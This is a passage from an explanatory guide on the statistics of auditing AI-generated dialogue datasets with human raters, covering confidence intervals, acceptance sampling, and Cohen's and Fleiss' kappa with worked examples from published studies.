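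Some teams may prefer to average the ratings and report that 180 of the 200, or 90%, were passes. That figure is legitimate, but the sample size is still 100, because two ratings of the same dialogue are not independent evidence about the dataset. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one test question as independent, and recommends averaging within each question first. Here, averaging each dialogue's two ratings gives 100 scores of 1, 0.5 or 0, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Treating the 200 ratings as independent understates the standard error as 2.1 points.

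### The margin of error

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a pass rate p among n dialogues is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when p is close to 100%, as it tends to be in audits. If all 100 sampled dialogues pass, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that none of the other 9,900 would fail. If 98 pass, the upper end is above 100%.

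Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the problem goes beyond these obvious cases. With samples of 100, the textbook 95% interval includes the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. Larger samples do not reliably help. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 items to 79.2% with 592. These jumps occur because counts are whole numbers, while the formula assumes a smooth curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated AI evaluations with true pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that with samples of 100 the interval included the true rate 92.5% of the time.

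Both papers favor an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Its formula is longer but needs only a calculator:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 85 passes in 100, p + z²/(2n) is 0.869, the part after the ± sign is 0.073, and the divisor is 1.038. The result is 0.837 ± 0.070, or about 77% to 91%. The formula pulls the middle of the interval toward 50%, so the interval extends further below 85%, where the true rate has more room to differ.

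| Rule | Dialogues that pass | Wilson 95% interval | Implied failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both psychologists must approve | 85 | 77% to 91% | 930 to 2,330 |
| One approval is enough | 95 | 89% to 98% | 220 to 1,120 |

Wilson's interval also gives sensible results when the pass rate is at or near 0% or 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots step in to protect a user, ran each condition 30 times, and in several conditions the chatbot did the same thing every time. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is 89% to 100%. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues recommend adding two passes and two fails to the counts and using the textbook formula, which is simpler and gives similar results. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals worked about as well as Wilson's. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is popular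 but did poorly in their simulations, and Arawjo also advises against it for samples under 100.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which dialogues were drawn, not for faults that raters miss. If the psychologists read 1,000 dialogues and their ratings split in the same proportions, the two intervals would shrink to 83% to 87% and 93% to 96%, but the team would still have to choose which combining rule to use.

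### Dialogues from the same seed case

Generated dialogues often share a seed case, meaning the patient, post or profile that the model started from. Mandal and colleagues, for example, produced 760 sessions from 76 diagrams of how a client's thoughts, feelings and behaviors affect one another. The diagrams came from the therapy transcripts of just six patients. Dialogues generated from the same seed case may therefore share its faults.

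Whether similarity between dialogues affects the interval depends on how the team draws the sample and what it wants to claim. A simple random sample from the full list gives a valid interval for that dataset, however similar the dialogues are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the general point that similarity within groups does not by itself make clustering a problem, and that the sampling method matters.

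If the team draws 20 seed cases and reads five dialogues from each, the 100 dialogues provide less information than 100 unrelated ones, because dialogues from the same case tend to be similar. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of dialogues per seed case and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 100 dialogues provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. The interval for 85 passes then widens from 77–91% to about 73–92%.

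The effect can be much larger. Miller calculated standard errors for reading tests in which several questions refer to one passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on another. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had models play games repeatedly under the same conditions. Intervals that allowed for the repetition were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that did not.

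Statistical corrections need many groups to work well. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction still gave inaccurate intervals in small samples. It is simpler to draw 100 seed cases and read one dialogue from each, weighting the results if some cases produced more dialogues than others.

Clustering also matters if the team wants to claim that its method would produce good dialogues for new clients. Mandal and colleagues' dataset contains 760 sessions covering six patients. A random sample of 100 would represent those sessions well, but it would contain about 17 sessions per patient and provide little evidence about clients unlike those six. Reading all 760 sessions would not solve this problem, because they cover the same six patients.

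### When no dialogue fails

Suppose the psychologists check the 100 dialogues for a fault, such as the counselor giving a client instructions for self-harm, and find no cases. The fault's true rate could still be above zero.

If a share f of the dataset has the fault, the chance that one randomly drawn dialogue is free of it is 1 − f, and the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

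(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.00. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

With no failures in 100 dialogues, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, or nearly 300 failures in 10,000 dialogues. This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the top. Wilson's two-sided interval splits that risk equally between its two ends and reaches 3.7% for the same sample. Either is acceptable if the team says which it used.

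In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications to calculate 3/n before drawing conclusions. They restrict the rule to samples above 30, so it doesn't suit questions that apply to only a few dialogues. If clients mention suicide in eight of the 100 dialogues and the counselor responds properly in all eight, the exact calculation uses a sample of eight, not 100, and gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate.

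Quigley and colleagues object that the rule gives a worst case and is a poor guide to the most likely rate. They suggest 2/(5n) as the best single estimate after zero events, which is 0.4% for a sample of 100, or 40 dialogues in 10,000. That estimate may be better for comparing two generators, but the upper bound is more relevant to a decision about releasing possibly dangerous data. The rule also applies only when the sample contains no failures. With one failure in 100, the one-sided upper bound is about 4.7%.

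### How many dialogues to read

The table compares the usual sample of 100 dialogues with other sample sizes. For each size, it shows the interval if 90% of the dialogues passed and the failure rates that could be ruled out if none failed.

| Dialogues read | Wilson 95% interval if 90% pass | Width in percentage points | One-sided upper bound on failures if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17.0 | 5.8% |
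| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 11.9 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 8.4 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 5.9 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 | 0.3% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many dialogues, because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. When no dialogue in the sample fails, the upper bound on the failure rate shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the sample size. Even then, showing that fewer than one dialogue in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 dialogues with no failures.

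A random sample of 100 dialogues estimates the pass rate of a dataset of a million almost exactly as precisely as that of a dataset of 10,000. Precision depends on the number of draws, and each draw has the same chance of finding a fault whether 1,000 dialogues in 10,000 are faulty or 100,000 in a million. The size of the dataset matters only when the sample uses up a noticeable part of it. Statisticians then multiply the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the dataset and n is the size of the sample, a factor set out in *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size*. For a sample of 100, this factor is 0.995 with 10,000 dialogues and 0.949 with 1,000, so *KMI*'s small size reduces its standard error by about 5%. A team that reports reading "1% of the data" also needs to give the number of dialogues so that readers can judge the precision.

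### Setting an acceptance rule in advance

A team that sees the pass rate before deciding what rate is good enough will be tempted to approve whatever it got. Manufacturers avoid this by setting an acceptance plan in advance. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, defines such a plan by the number of items to inspect and the maximum number of failures that still allows the batch to be accepted.

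To choose the sample size and the number of failures it will allow, the team first picks a failure rate it would be happy to release and one it would not tolerate, such as 5% and 15%. If it reads 100 dialogues and accepts the dataset with eight or fewer failures, it will wrongly reject a dataset with a 5% failure rate about 6% of the time. Quality engineers call this the producer's risk. The consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad dataset, is about 3% when the failure rate is 15%.

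| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance with up to 8 failures in 100 | Chance of acceptance with no failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% | 90% |
| 1% | over 99% | 37% |
| 3% | over 99% | 5% |
| 5% | 94% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Allowing more failures reduces the producer's risk but increases the consumer's. Only a larger sample can reduce both. The result is partly luck when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, as the 10% row shows, so a team that needs a firm decision in that range has to read more dialogues.

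The last column is a plan for critical failures, which a team might run on the same 100 dialogues alongside the looser rule. It rejects a dataset about 95% of the time when 3% of the dialogues have a dangerous fault, but it accepts a dataset 90% of the time when one dialogue in 1,000 has the fault. It would be too strict for minor flaws, since it would reject 63% of datasets with a failure rate of only 1%.

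The plan has to specify how to combine the raters' verdicts, because the same ratings can lead to opposite decisions. In the running example, the dataset is rejected under the strict rule, which produces 15 failures, but accepted under the lenient rule, which produces 5.

A team also has to rule out drawing a new sample after its dataset fails, because each extra sample gives the dataset another chance to pass by luck. A dataset with 10% failures has a 32% chance of passing on one sample of 100, but a 69% chance of passing at least once in three such samples. If the team wants the option of a second sample, it should say so beforehand and base the decision on both samples together.

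## Calculating Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

In the running example, psychologists A and B gave the same rating to 90 of the 100 dialogues, but chance could account for much of that agreement. Jacob Cohen published his kappa statistic in 1960 to measure how far two raters' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

### Cohen's kappa

The formula for kappa, written κ, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

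Observed agreement here is 0.90. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall pass rates but assigned their ratings at random. A and B each pass 90% of dialogues, so both would pass the same dialogue 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44

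The same calculation is easier to follow in whole dialogues:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 81 | 85 |
| Both fail | 1 | 5 |
| One passes, the other fails | 18 | 10 |

By chance, A and B would agree on 82 of the 100 dialogues, leaving 18 on which they could improve on chance. They agreed on 90, eight more than chance predicts, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44. Kappa would be 1 if they had agreed on all 100, 0 if they had agreed on 82, and negative if they had agreed on fewer. It is undefined when both raters pass every dialogue, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Smitmanis Lyle and colleagues had this problem with five items of their Stockholm checklist, on which all eight raters gave identical answers.

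Chance agreement is better understood as a baseline, the agreement expected from raters whose verdicts carry no information about individual dialogues. Psychologists who have read a transcript are not guessing. In the 2012 article *Interrater reliability*, McHugh objects that the chance term assumes raters guess on every item, independently and at their usual rates, and that none of this can be taken for granted. McHugh recommends reporting both percentage agreement and kappa, but would accept the percentage alone if the raters are well trained and unlikely to guess. That exception is risky in an audit of filtered data, where a careful rater and one who passes nearly everything can still agree on 90% of dialogues.

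A checklist produces one kappa per question. A team can summarize these by averaging them or by pooling, which means averaging observed agreement and chance agreement across questions, then applying the formula once. If a second question had an observed agreement of 0.80 and a chance agreement of 0.50, its kappa would be 0.60. The average of the two kappas is 0.52, while the pooled value is (0.85 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.56. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) cites simulations by De Vries and colleagues in which pooling usually came closer to the true value. Pooling also works when one of the kappas is undefined. Either summary can hide a question on which the raters hardly agreed, so the team should publish the separate values too.

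### Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss published a related statistic for any fixed number of ratings per dialogue. Suppose that in another audit of 100 dialogues, three psychologists rate each one:

| Passes | Fails | Dialogues | Share of rater pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

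Three raters form three pairs. When all three give the same rating, every pair agrees. When one dissents, only the other two agree with each other. In general, if x of J raters pass a dialogue, the share of agreeing pairs is:

(x(x − 1) + (J − x)(J − x − 1)) ÷ (J(J − 1))

Observed agreement is the mean of these shares over all the dialogues. Here 86 dialogues have a share of 1 and 14 have a share of 1/3, so observed agreement is (86 + 14/3) ÷ 100 = 0.907.

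Fleiss calculated chance agreement by pooling all the ratings. The psychologists gave 80 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 264 passes in 300 ratings, or 88%. Two ratings drawn at random from the pool would both be passes 0.88² = 77.4% of the time and both fails 0.12² = 1.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.789.

κ = (0.907 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789) = 0.118 ÷ 0.211 = 0.56

To calculate chance agreement, Cohen multiplied the two raters' own pass rates and did the same with their fail rates, whereas Fleiss squared the pooled rates. The results are identical when both raters pass dialogues equally often, as A and B do, so both formulas give a kappa of 0.44. They differ when one rater is stricter. If A had passed 95 dialogues and B 85, and they had still agreed on 90, Cohen's chance agreement would be 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815 and his kappa 0.46. Fleiss' chance agreement would remain 0.82 and his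 kappa 0.44. Cohen's kappa is slightly higher for the same 90 agreements because his formula accounts for the difference in strictness, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

Fleiss' formula requires only the number of passes each dialogue received, not who gave them, so different psychologists can rate different dialogues. A team could have 12 people read 25 dialogues each and get three ratings for each of 100 dialogues, without anyone having to read them all.

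However, Fleiss' kappa cannot show whether one rater consistently disagrees with the others. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014), a study of physiotherapists, found that the multi-rater kappa was close to the average of the pairwise kappas and could hide pairs with unusually high or low agreement. If the same three psychologists had rated every dialogue in the example above, and one of them, C, had been the dissenter in all 14 split dialogues, the other two would have a Cohen's kappa of 1 with each other and only 0.39 with C, but Fleiss' kappa would still be 0.56. When the same people rate every dialogue, the team should also calculate the pairwise kappas.

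The minimum of the scale also depends on the number of raters. Moons and Vandervieren give it as −1/(J − 1) for J raters, which is −1 for two raters but only −0.5 for three. Three raters would reach −0.5 if every dialogue received two passes and one fail.

### The interval around kappa

Another random sample of 100 dialogues would have produced a different kappa. The formula that McHugh gives for its standard error is:

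√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (n × (1 − chance agreement)²))

For A and B, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ (100 × 0.18²)) = 0.167. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.33 and a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.77, so the psychologists may agree barely more often than chance would predict, or quite well. McHugh's example has a much narrower interval, 0.78 to 0.92, partly because it uses 222 ratings instead of 100 and partly because chance agreement is only 0.57. Kappa's denominator is one minus chance agreement, which is only 0.18 for A and B, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

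This formula is approximate because it treats chance agreement as known, although the team estimated it from the same sample. A longer formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, allows for this and gives 0.16 to 0.73.

A team whose raters read 100 of 10,000 dialogues needs a confidence interval for percentage agreement if it wants to know how often they would agree across all 10,000. For 90 agreements in 100, Wilson's method gives 83% to 94%. McHugh considers such an interval largely unnecessary because percentage agreement is a direct measure and not an estimate, but that is true only of the 100 dialogues the raters read.

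The bootstrap avoids these formulas. A program draws 100 dialogues at random from the 100 in the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each dialogue keeps its original ratings. The program then calculates kappa for the new set. Moons and Vandervieren advise repeating this process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form the interval, which for A and B runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. If several dialogues share a seed case and the team sampled by seed case, the program should draw seed cases, each with all its dialogues, instead of individual dialogues.

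The bootstrap is just as easy to use for Fleiss' kappa, but it cannot compensate for having too few fails. A and B agreed on a fail for only five dialogues, and about 4% of the resamples would include one such dialogue or none, which pulls kappa close to zero. All these intervals also treat the raters as fixed, so they apply to A and B rating other dialogues from the same dataset, not to two different psychologists.

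### Planning the sample for kappa

A sample large enough to estimate the pass rate may be far too small to estimate kappa. If A and B had both rated only 30 dialogues, the minimum McHugh suggests, and split them in the same proportions, the approximate interval for kappa would run from −0.15 to above 1. This matters when a team saves money by giving most dialogues to only one rater, because only the dialogues rated by two people count toward kappa.

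Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, describe two ways to choose the number of cases. A team can decide how precise its estimate of kappa should be. If it expects a kappa of 0.70 and wants to estimate it to within 0.05, it needs 784 cases. Alternatively, the team can set a minimum acceptable kappa and test whether the true value is higher. With a minimum of 0.60 and an expected value of 0.70, it needs 503 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

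Both examples assume that half of the ratings fall into each category. If 90% are passes, the formula behind the second example requires about 1,340 cases instead of 503. Uneven ratings also make the running example less precise. Narrowing its margin from 0.33 to 0.10 would take about 1,070 dialogues, compared with about 310 if the psychologists had passed half of the dialogues and kappa were the same.

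Sim and Wright (2005), in *The kappa statistic in reliability studies*, published a widely used table of sample sizes for this kind of test. The required sample size depends heavily on the minimum kappa chosen. *Application of the #Enzian classification for endometriosis on MRI* followed their recommendations and calculated a sample of only 22 patients, because the researchers expected a kappa of at least 0.60 and set out to show that it was not zero. Ruling out zero is a very low standard for trained clinicians, who would meet it by agreeing slightly more often than chance.

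More demanding comparisons need more cases, as the tables in Bujang and Baharum (2017), *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*, show. For yes-or-no ratings that split evenly and an 80% chance of success, they list:

| Minimum kappa to rule out | Expected kappa | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 363 |

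A usual audit of 100 dialogues can be too small to distinguish a kappa of 0.80 from 0.60. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, a clinical audit with three raters, planned for 108 patients to make this comparison. For two raters who pass 90% of dialogues, the formula in Monti and colleagues' example requires about 335 dialogues.

The expected pass rate therefore belongs in the plan, and a pilot round can give a rough estimate. Campagna, Lauri and colleagues (2024), in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, used Sim and Wright's table to set a sample size of 59 scans. In the first reading, however, each of their three doctors called only four or five scans positive, so their evidence about agreement on infections came from a few patients. They relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by skewed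 ratings.

Simulation is useful for designs that the published tables do not cover. *Do orthopaedic surgeons agree on the willingness-to-randomize young patients with meniscal tears* simulated ratings for 18 combinations of agreement and prevalence. The study used 30 surgeons and 20 patient videos, which kept the 95% interval for Fleiss' kappa to a total width of about 0.4 or less. An audit team can do the same with its own numbers of raters and dialogues.

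### What to call a kappa of 0.44

Most papers describe their kappa value with an adjective, usually from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. McHugh proposed a stricter scale for health research. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists all of McHugh's bands.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | None |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
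| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal (to 0.39) |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak (0.40 to 0.59) |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate (0.60 to 0.79) |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Strong (0.80 to 0.90), then almost perfect |

A and B's kappa of 0.44 and the three-rater example's 0.56 are both "moderate" on the first scale and "weak" on the second. Without a named scale, "moderate" could mean 0.45 in one paper and 0.75 in another. Some researchers publish both labels, as in *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood-flow recordings. The orthopedic study used a third scale, on which anything from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to moderate".

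None of these boundaries is based on evidence about how much agreement is enough. Moons and Vandervieren note that the Landis and Koch scale has more than 92,000 citations but comes from its creators' personal experience with two-by-two tables. It also doesn't account for the number of raters, categories or cases. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which used the scale, Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

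McHugh, who attributes the older scale to Cohen, argues for replacing it because 61% agreement would mean that almost 40% of the data are faulty, which no clinical laboratory could accept. This argument mistakes kappa for percent agreement. If two raters each pass 90% of dialogues, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to an observed agreement of 93%. The argument also wrongly equates agreement with accuracy. McHugh's conclusion that any kappa below 0.60 is inadequate may be a sensible precaution when patients could be harmed, but it is a convention, like the older scale.

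The interval from 0.12 to 0.77 crosses four bands on either scale, so a single label for A and B conveys much more certainty than the data support. Moons and Vandervieren recommend a method, originally from the statistician Kilem Gwet, that accounts for this uncertainty. To use it, a team finds the share of bootstrap results in each band, adds the shares from the top band down, and reports the first band at which the total exceeds 95%. In their example, three teachers graded six students' answers with a kappa of 0.69, which would normally be labeled "substantial", but the method supports only "fair".

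For A and B, about 12% of the bootstrap results would be above 0.60, 59% above 0.40 and 93% above 0.20. The cumulative share passes 95% only when the band from 0 to 0.20 is included, so the cautious label is "slight". The method still depends on Landis and Koch's boundaries, but it makes a small sample less likely to receive a favorable label by chance. A team that wants a threshold can choose one before rating begins, justify it by the intended use of the data, and publish the kappa and its interval whatever the result.

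### Statistics for other kinds of rating

The right statistic depends on the form of the ratings and on who rated what.

| Ratings | Usual statistic |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or other unordered categories, from the same two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| The same kinds of category, with three or more ratings per dialogue | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered categories, such as pass, partial and fail, from two raters | Weighted kappa |
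| Categories or scores with some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |

Cohen's kappa treats a disagreement between "pass" and "partial" the same as one between "pass" and "fail". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 5, two scores that differ by one point get 75% of full credit with linear weights and 94% with quadratic weights. Li and colleagues recalculated agreement between two laboratory instruments that sorted urine results into three ordered categories. The instruments disagreed on 40 of 620 results, always by one category. Kappa was 0.86 without weights, 0.91 with linear weights, and 0.95 with quadratic weights.

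A paper that reports weighted kappa should name the weights. Giving partial credit when raters choose neighboring categories is inappropriate if the boundary between those categories determines whether a dialogue is safe to release. With only two categories, every disagreement is a full disagreement, so weighted kappa equals Cohen's unweighted kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with categories, ranks or scores, and it can include dialogues that some raters skipped, as long as at least two rated each one. For complete pass-or-fail ratings, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, and both give 0.56 in the three-rater example. Moons and Vandervieren extended Fleiss' kappa to allow varying numbers of raters and questions with more than one answer per rater. Their version would suit an audit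 in which psychologists tick every type of error they find in a dialogue.

For numerical scores, the ICC measures how much of the variation comes from real differences between dialogues rather than from the raters or random error. The choice between its versions matters when one rater is harsher. If B scores every dialogue exactly one point below A, an ICC for consistency is 1, as is an ordinary correlation. An ICC for absolute agreement is lower because it treats the one-point gap as disagreement. An audit with a fixed cutoff, such as releasing only dialogues that score 4 or more, needs the absolute version because B would reject some dialogues that A accepts.

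## Reading kappa when nearly every dialogue passes

Psychologists A and B gave the same rating to 90 of their 100 dialogues, yet their kappa was only 0.44. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990. It is common in audits of filtered data, and statisticians still disagree about whether it reflects a flaw in kappa or a weakness in the ratings.

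### The effect of the pass rate

Suppose A and B also audit a much worse dataset, in which each of them passes only half of the dialogues:

| | First dataset | Worse dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

A and B disagree on ten dialogues in each dataset, but kappa is nearly twice as high in the second, worse dataset. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking about kappa in terms of disagreements. By chance, A and B would disagree on 18 dialogues in the first dataset and 50 in the second. Ten disagreements are 56% of 18 and 20% of 50, and subtracting these shares from 1 gives kappas of 0.44 and 0.80.

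This is the prevalence effect. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI answers, explains that when one rating is very common, kappa depends almost entirely on the few items in the rarer category. For A and B, these are the 15 dialogues that at least one of them failed. If they had both failed two of the ten dialogues they disagreed on, one that only A had failed and one that only B had failed, kappa would have been 0.59. If A passed all 100 dialogues and B failed one, they would agree 99% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

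### The effect of a stricter rater

A and B's disagreements are split evenly, five in each direction. If all ten had gone one way, as in the earlier example where A passed 95 dialogues and B passed 85, kappa would be 0.46, and a reader who saw only kappa could not tell that one psychologist was stricter. That imbalance would be unlikely to be luck, because with two equally strict raters, all ten disagreements would go the same way only about once in 500 audits.

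This bias effect grows with the number of disagreements. Suppose two raters both pass 60 dialogues, both fail 10 and disagree about 30. If each rater passes 15 of those 30, kappa is 0.20. If one rater passes all 30, that rater passes 90 dialogues in total and the other only 60, but kappa is higher, at 0.29. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a second paradox. The simplest safeguard is to publish each rater's pass rate.

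### Nearly identical scores with a kappa below zero

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* provides a real example. It presents CPGBench, a general medical benchmark that tests whether language models recognize and follow clinical guidelines. A model wrote a conversation between a patient and a clinician for each of 32,155 guideline recommendations, and 56 clinicians licensed in China checked a random sample of 1,500 conversations.

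The clinicians scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for inclusion (whether it contained the intended recommendation), background (whether the earlier part of the conversation led up to that recommendation reasonably) and non-anomaly (whether everything in the conversation made clinical sense). Different clinicians then rescored 300 of the conversations.

The two groups gave identical inclusion scores 97.05% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. For background, 86.6% of the scores were identical and kappa was 0.29. Kappa for non-anomaly was much higher, at 0.72, although the clinicians probably agreed no more often than they did on background. Their non-anomaly scores were split fairly evenly, with 44.3% at 1 and about 55.5% at 0.5. With that split, a kappa of 0.72 implies identical scores for about 86% of the conversations.

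The researchers blame the low kappas on extreme imbalance. So many conversations got full marks that a few small differences were enough to pull kappa down. This is correct, but a kappa of −0.01 also suggests that the two groups never marked down the same conversation, though the clinicians agreed that nearly all the conversations were good. Suppose nine of the 300 pairs of inclusion scores differed, counting 0 and 0.5 as the same score. If no conversation was marked down by both groups, kappa would be between −0.02 and 0. If one was, kappa would be about 0.17.

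Kappa can be fairly high even when scores are skewed. In another part of the CPGBench validation, raters checked whether models had named the right guideline, and at least 87% of the 600 answers scored zero. When a second group rescored 150 of them, kappa was 0.73, which would be very unlikely unless the raters had mostly agreed on the few correct titles. For the other two judgments, whether a model had recognized a recommendation and whether it had followed one, kappa was 0.53 and 0.81.

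### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1

Two popular alternatives keep kappa's formula but change the value for chance agreement, which was 0.82 for A and B.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if each rater had tossed a fair coin. The formula then simplifies to 2 × observed agreement − 1, which is 0.80 for A and B. Any two raters who agree on 90% of dialogues get 0.80, whatever the pass rate, because PABAK only rescales percentage agreement.

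Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001. He assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess on the others with even odds, and that they agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from the ratings, taking a more even split between passes and fails as a sign of more guessing. If the raters' average pass rate is π, he estimates that at least one of them guessed on a share 4π(1 − π) of the items. They would agree on half of those by chance, so chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). For A and B, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

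AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.72 ÷ 0.82 = 0.88

AC1 also works with more than two raters. In the earlier example with three psychologists, AC1 is 0.88 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.56.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *PSYCHE*, used both alternatives to check the simulated patients they had built for testing psychiatric chatbots. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed seven simulated patients with different disorders and judged whether the model had portrayed 24 elements of each patient, such as mood and suicide risk, appropriately. They also interviewed a second copy of the patient with depression so that the researchers could check each psychiatrist's consistency. The researchers expected mostly favorable ratings and considered Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa unsuitable for such data. They reported 89% agreement and an AC1 of 0.87 between psychiatrists, and 94% agreement and a prevalence-adjusted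 kappa of 0.86 for repeat ratings by the same psychiatrist.

The psychiatrists rated 93% of the elements appropriate on average. With 89% agreement, this implies a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.15, though the estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded. A value of 0.15 would give readers a very different impression than 0.87.

### Agreement on passes and agreement on fails

Specific agreement separates the two kinds of rating. To calculate it for fails, the team doubles the number of dialogues that both raters failed and divides by the total number of fails they gave. A and B both failed five dialogues and gave ten fails each:

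Agreement on fails = (2 × 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.50

Agreement on passes = (2 × 85) ÷ (90 + 90) = 0.94

When one psychologist passed a dialogue, the other usually did too, but when one failed a dialogue, the other passed it half the time. Observed agreement is an average of the agreement rates for passes and fails, weighted by how common each rating is, so with a 90% pass rate it mostly reflects agreement on passes.

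The next table shows how the statistics change with the pass rate when two equally strict raters agree on 90 of 100 dialogues.

| Pass rate | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 | Agreement on passes | Agreement on fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
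| 95% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the bottom row, each rater fails five dialogues and they never fail the same one. AC1 is at its highest there.

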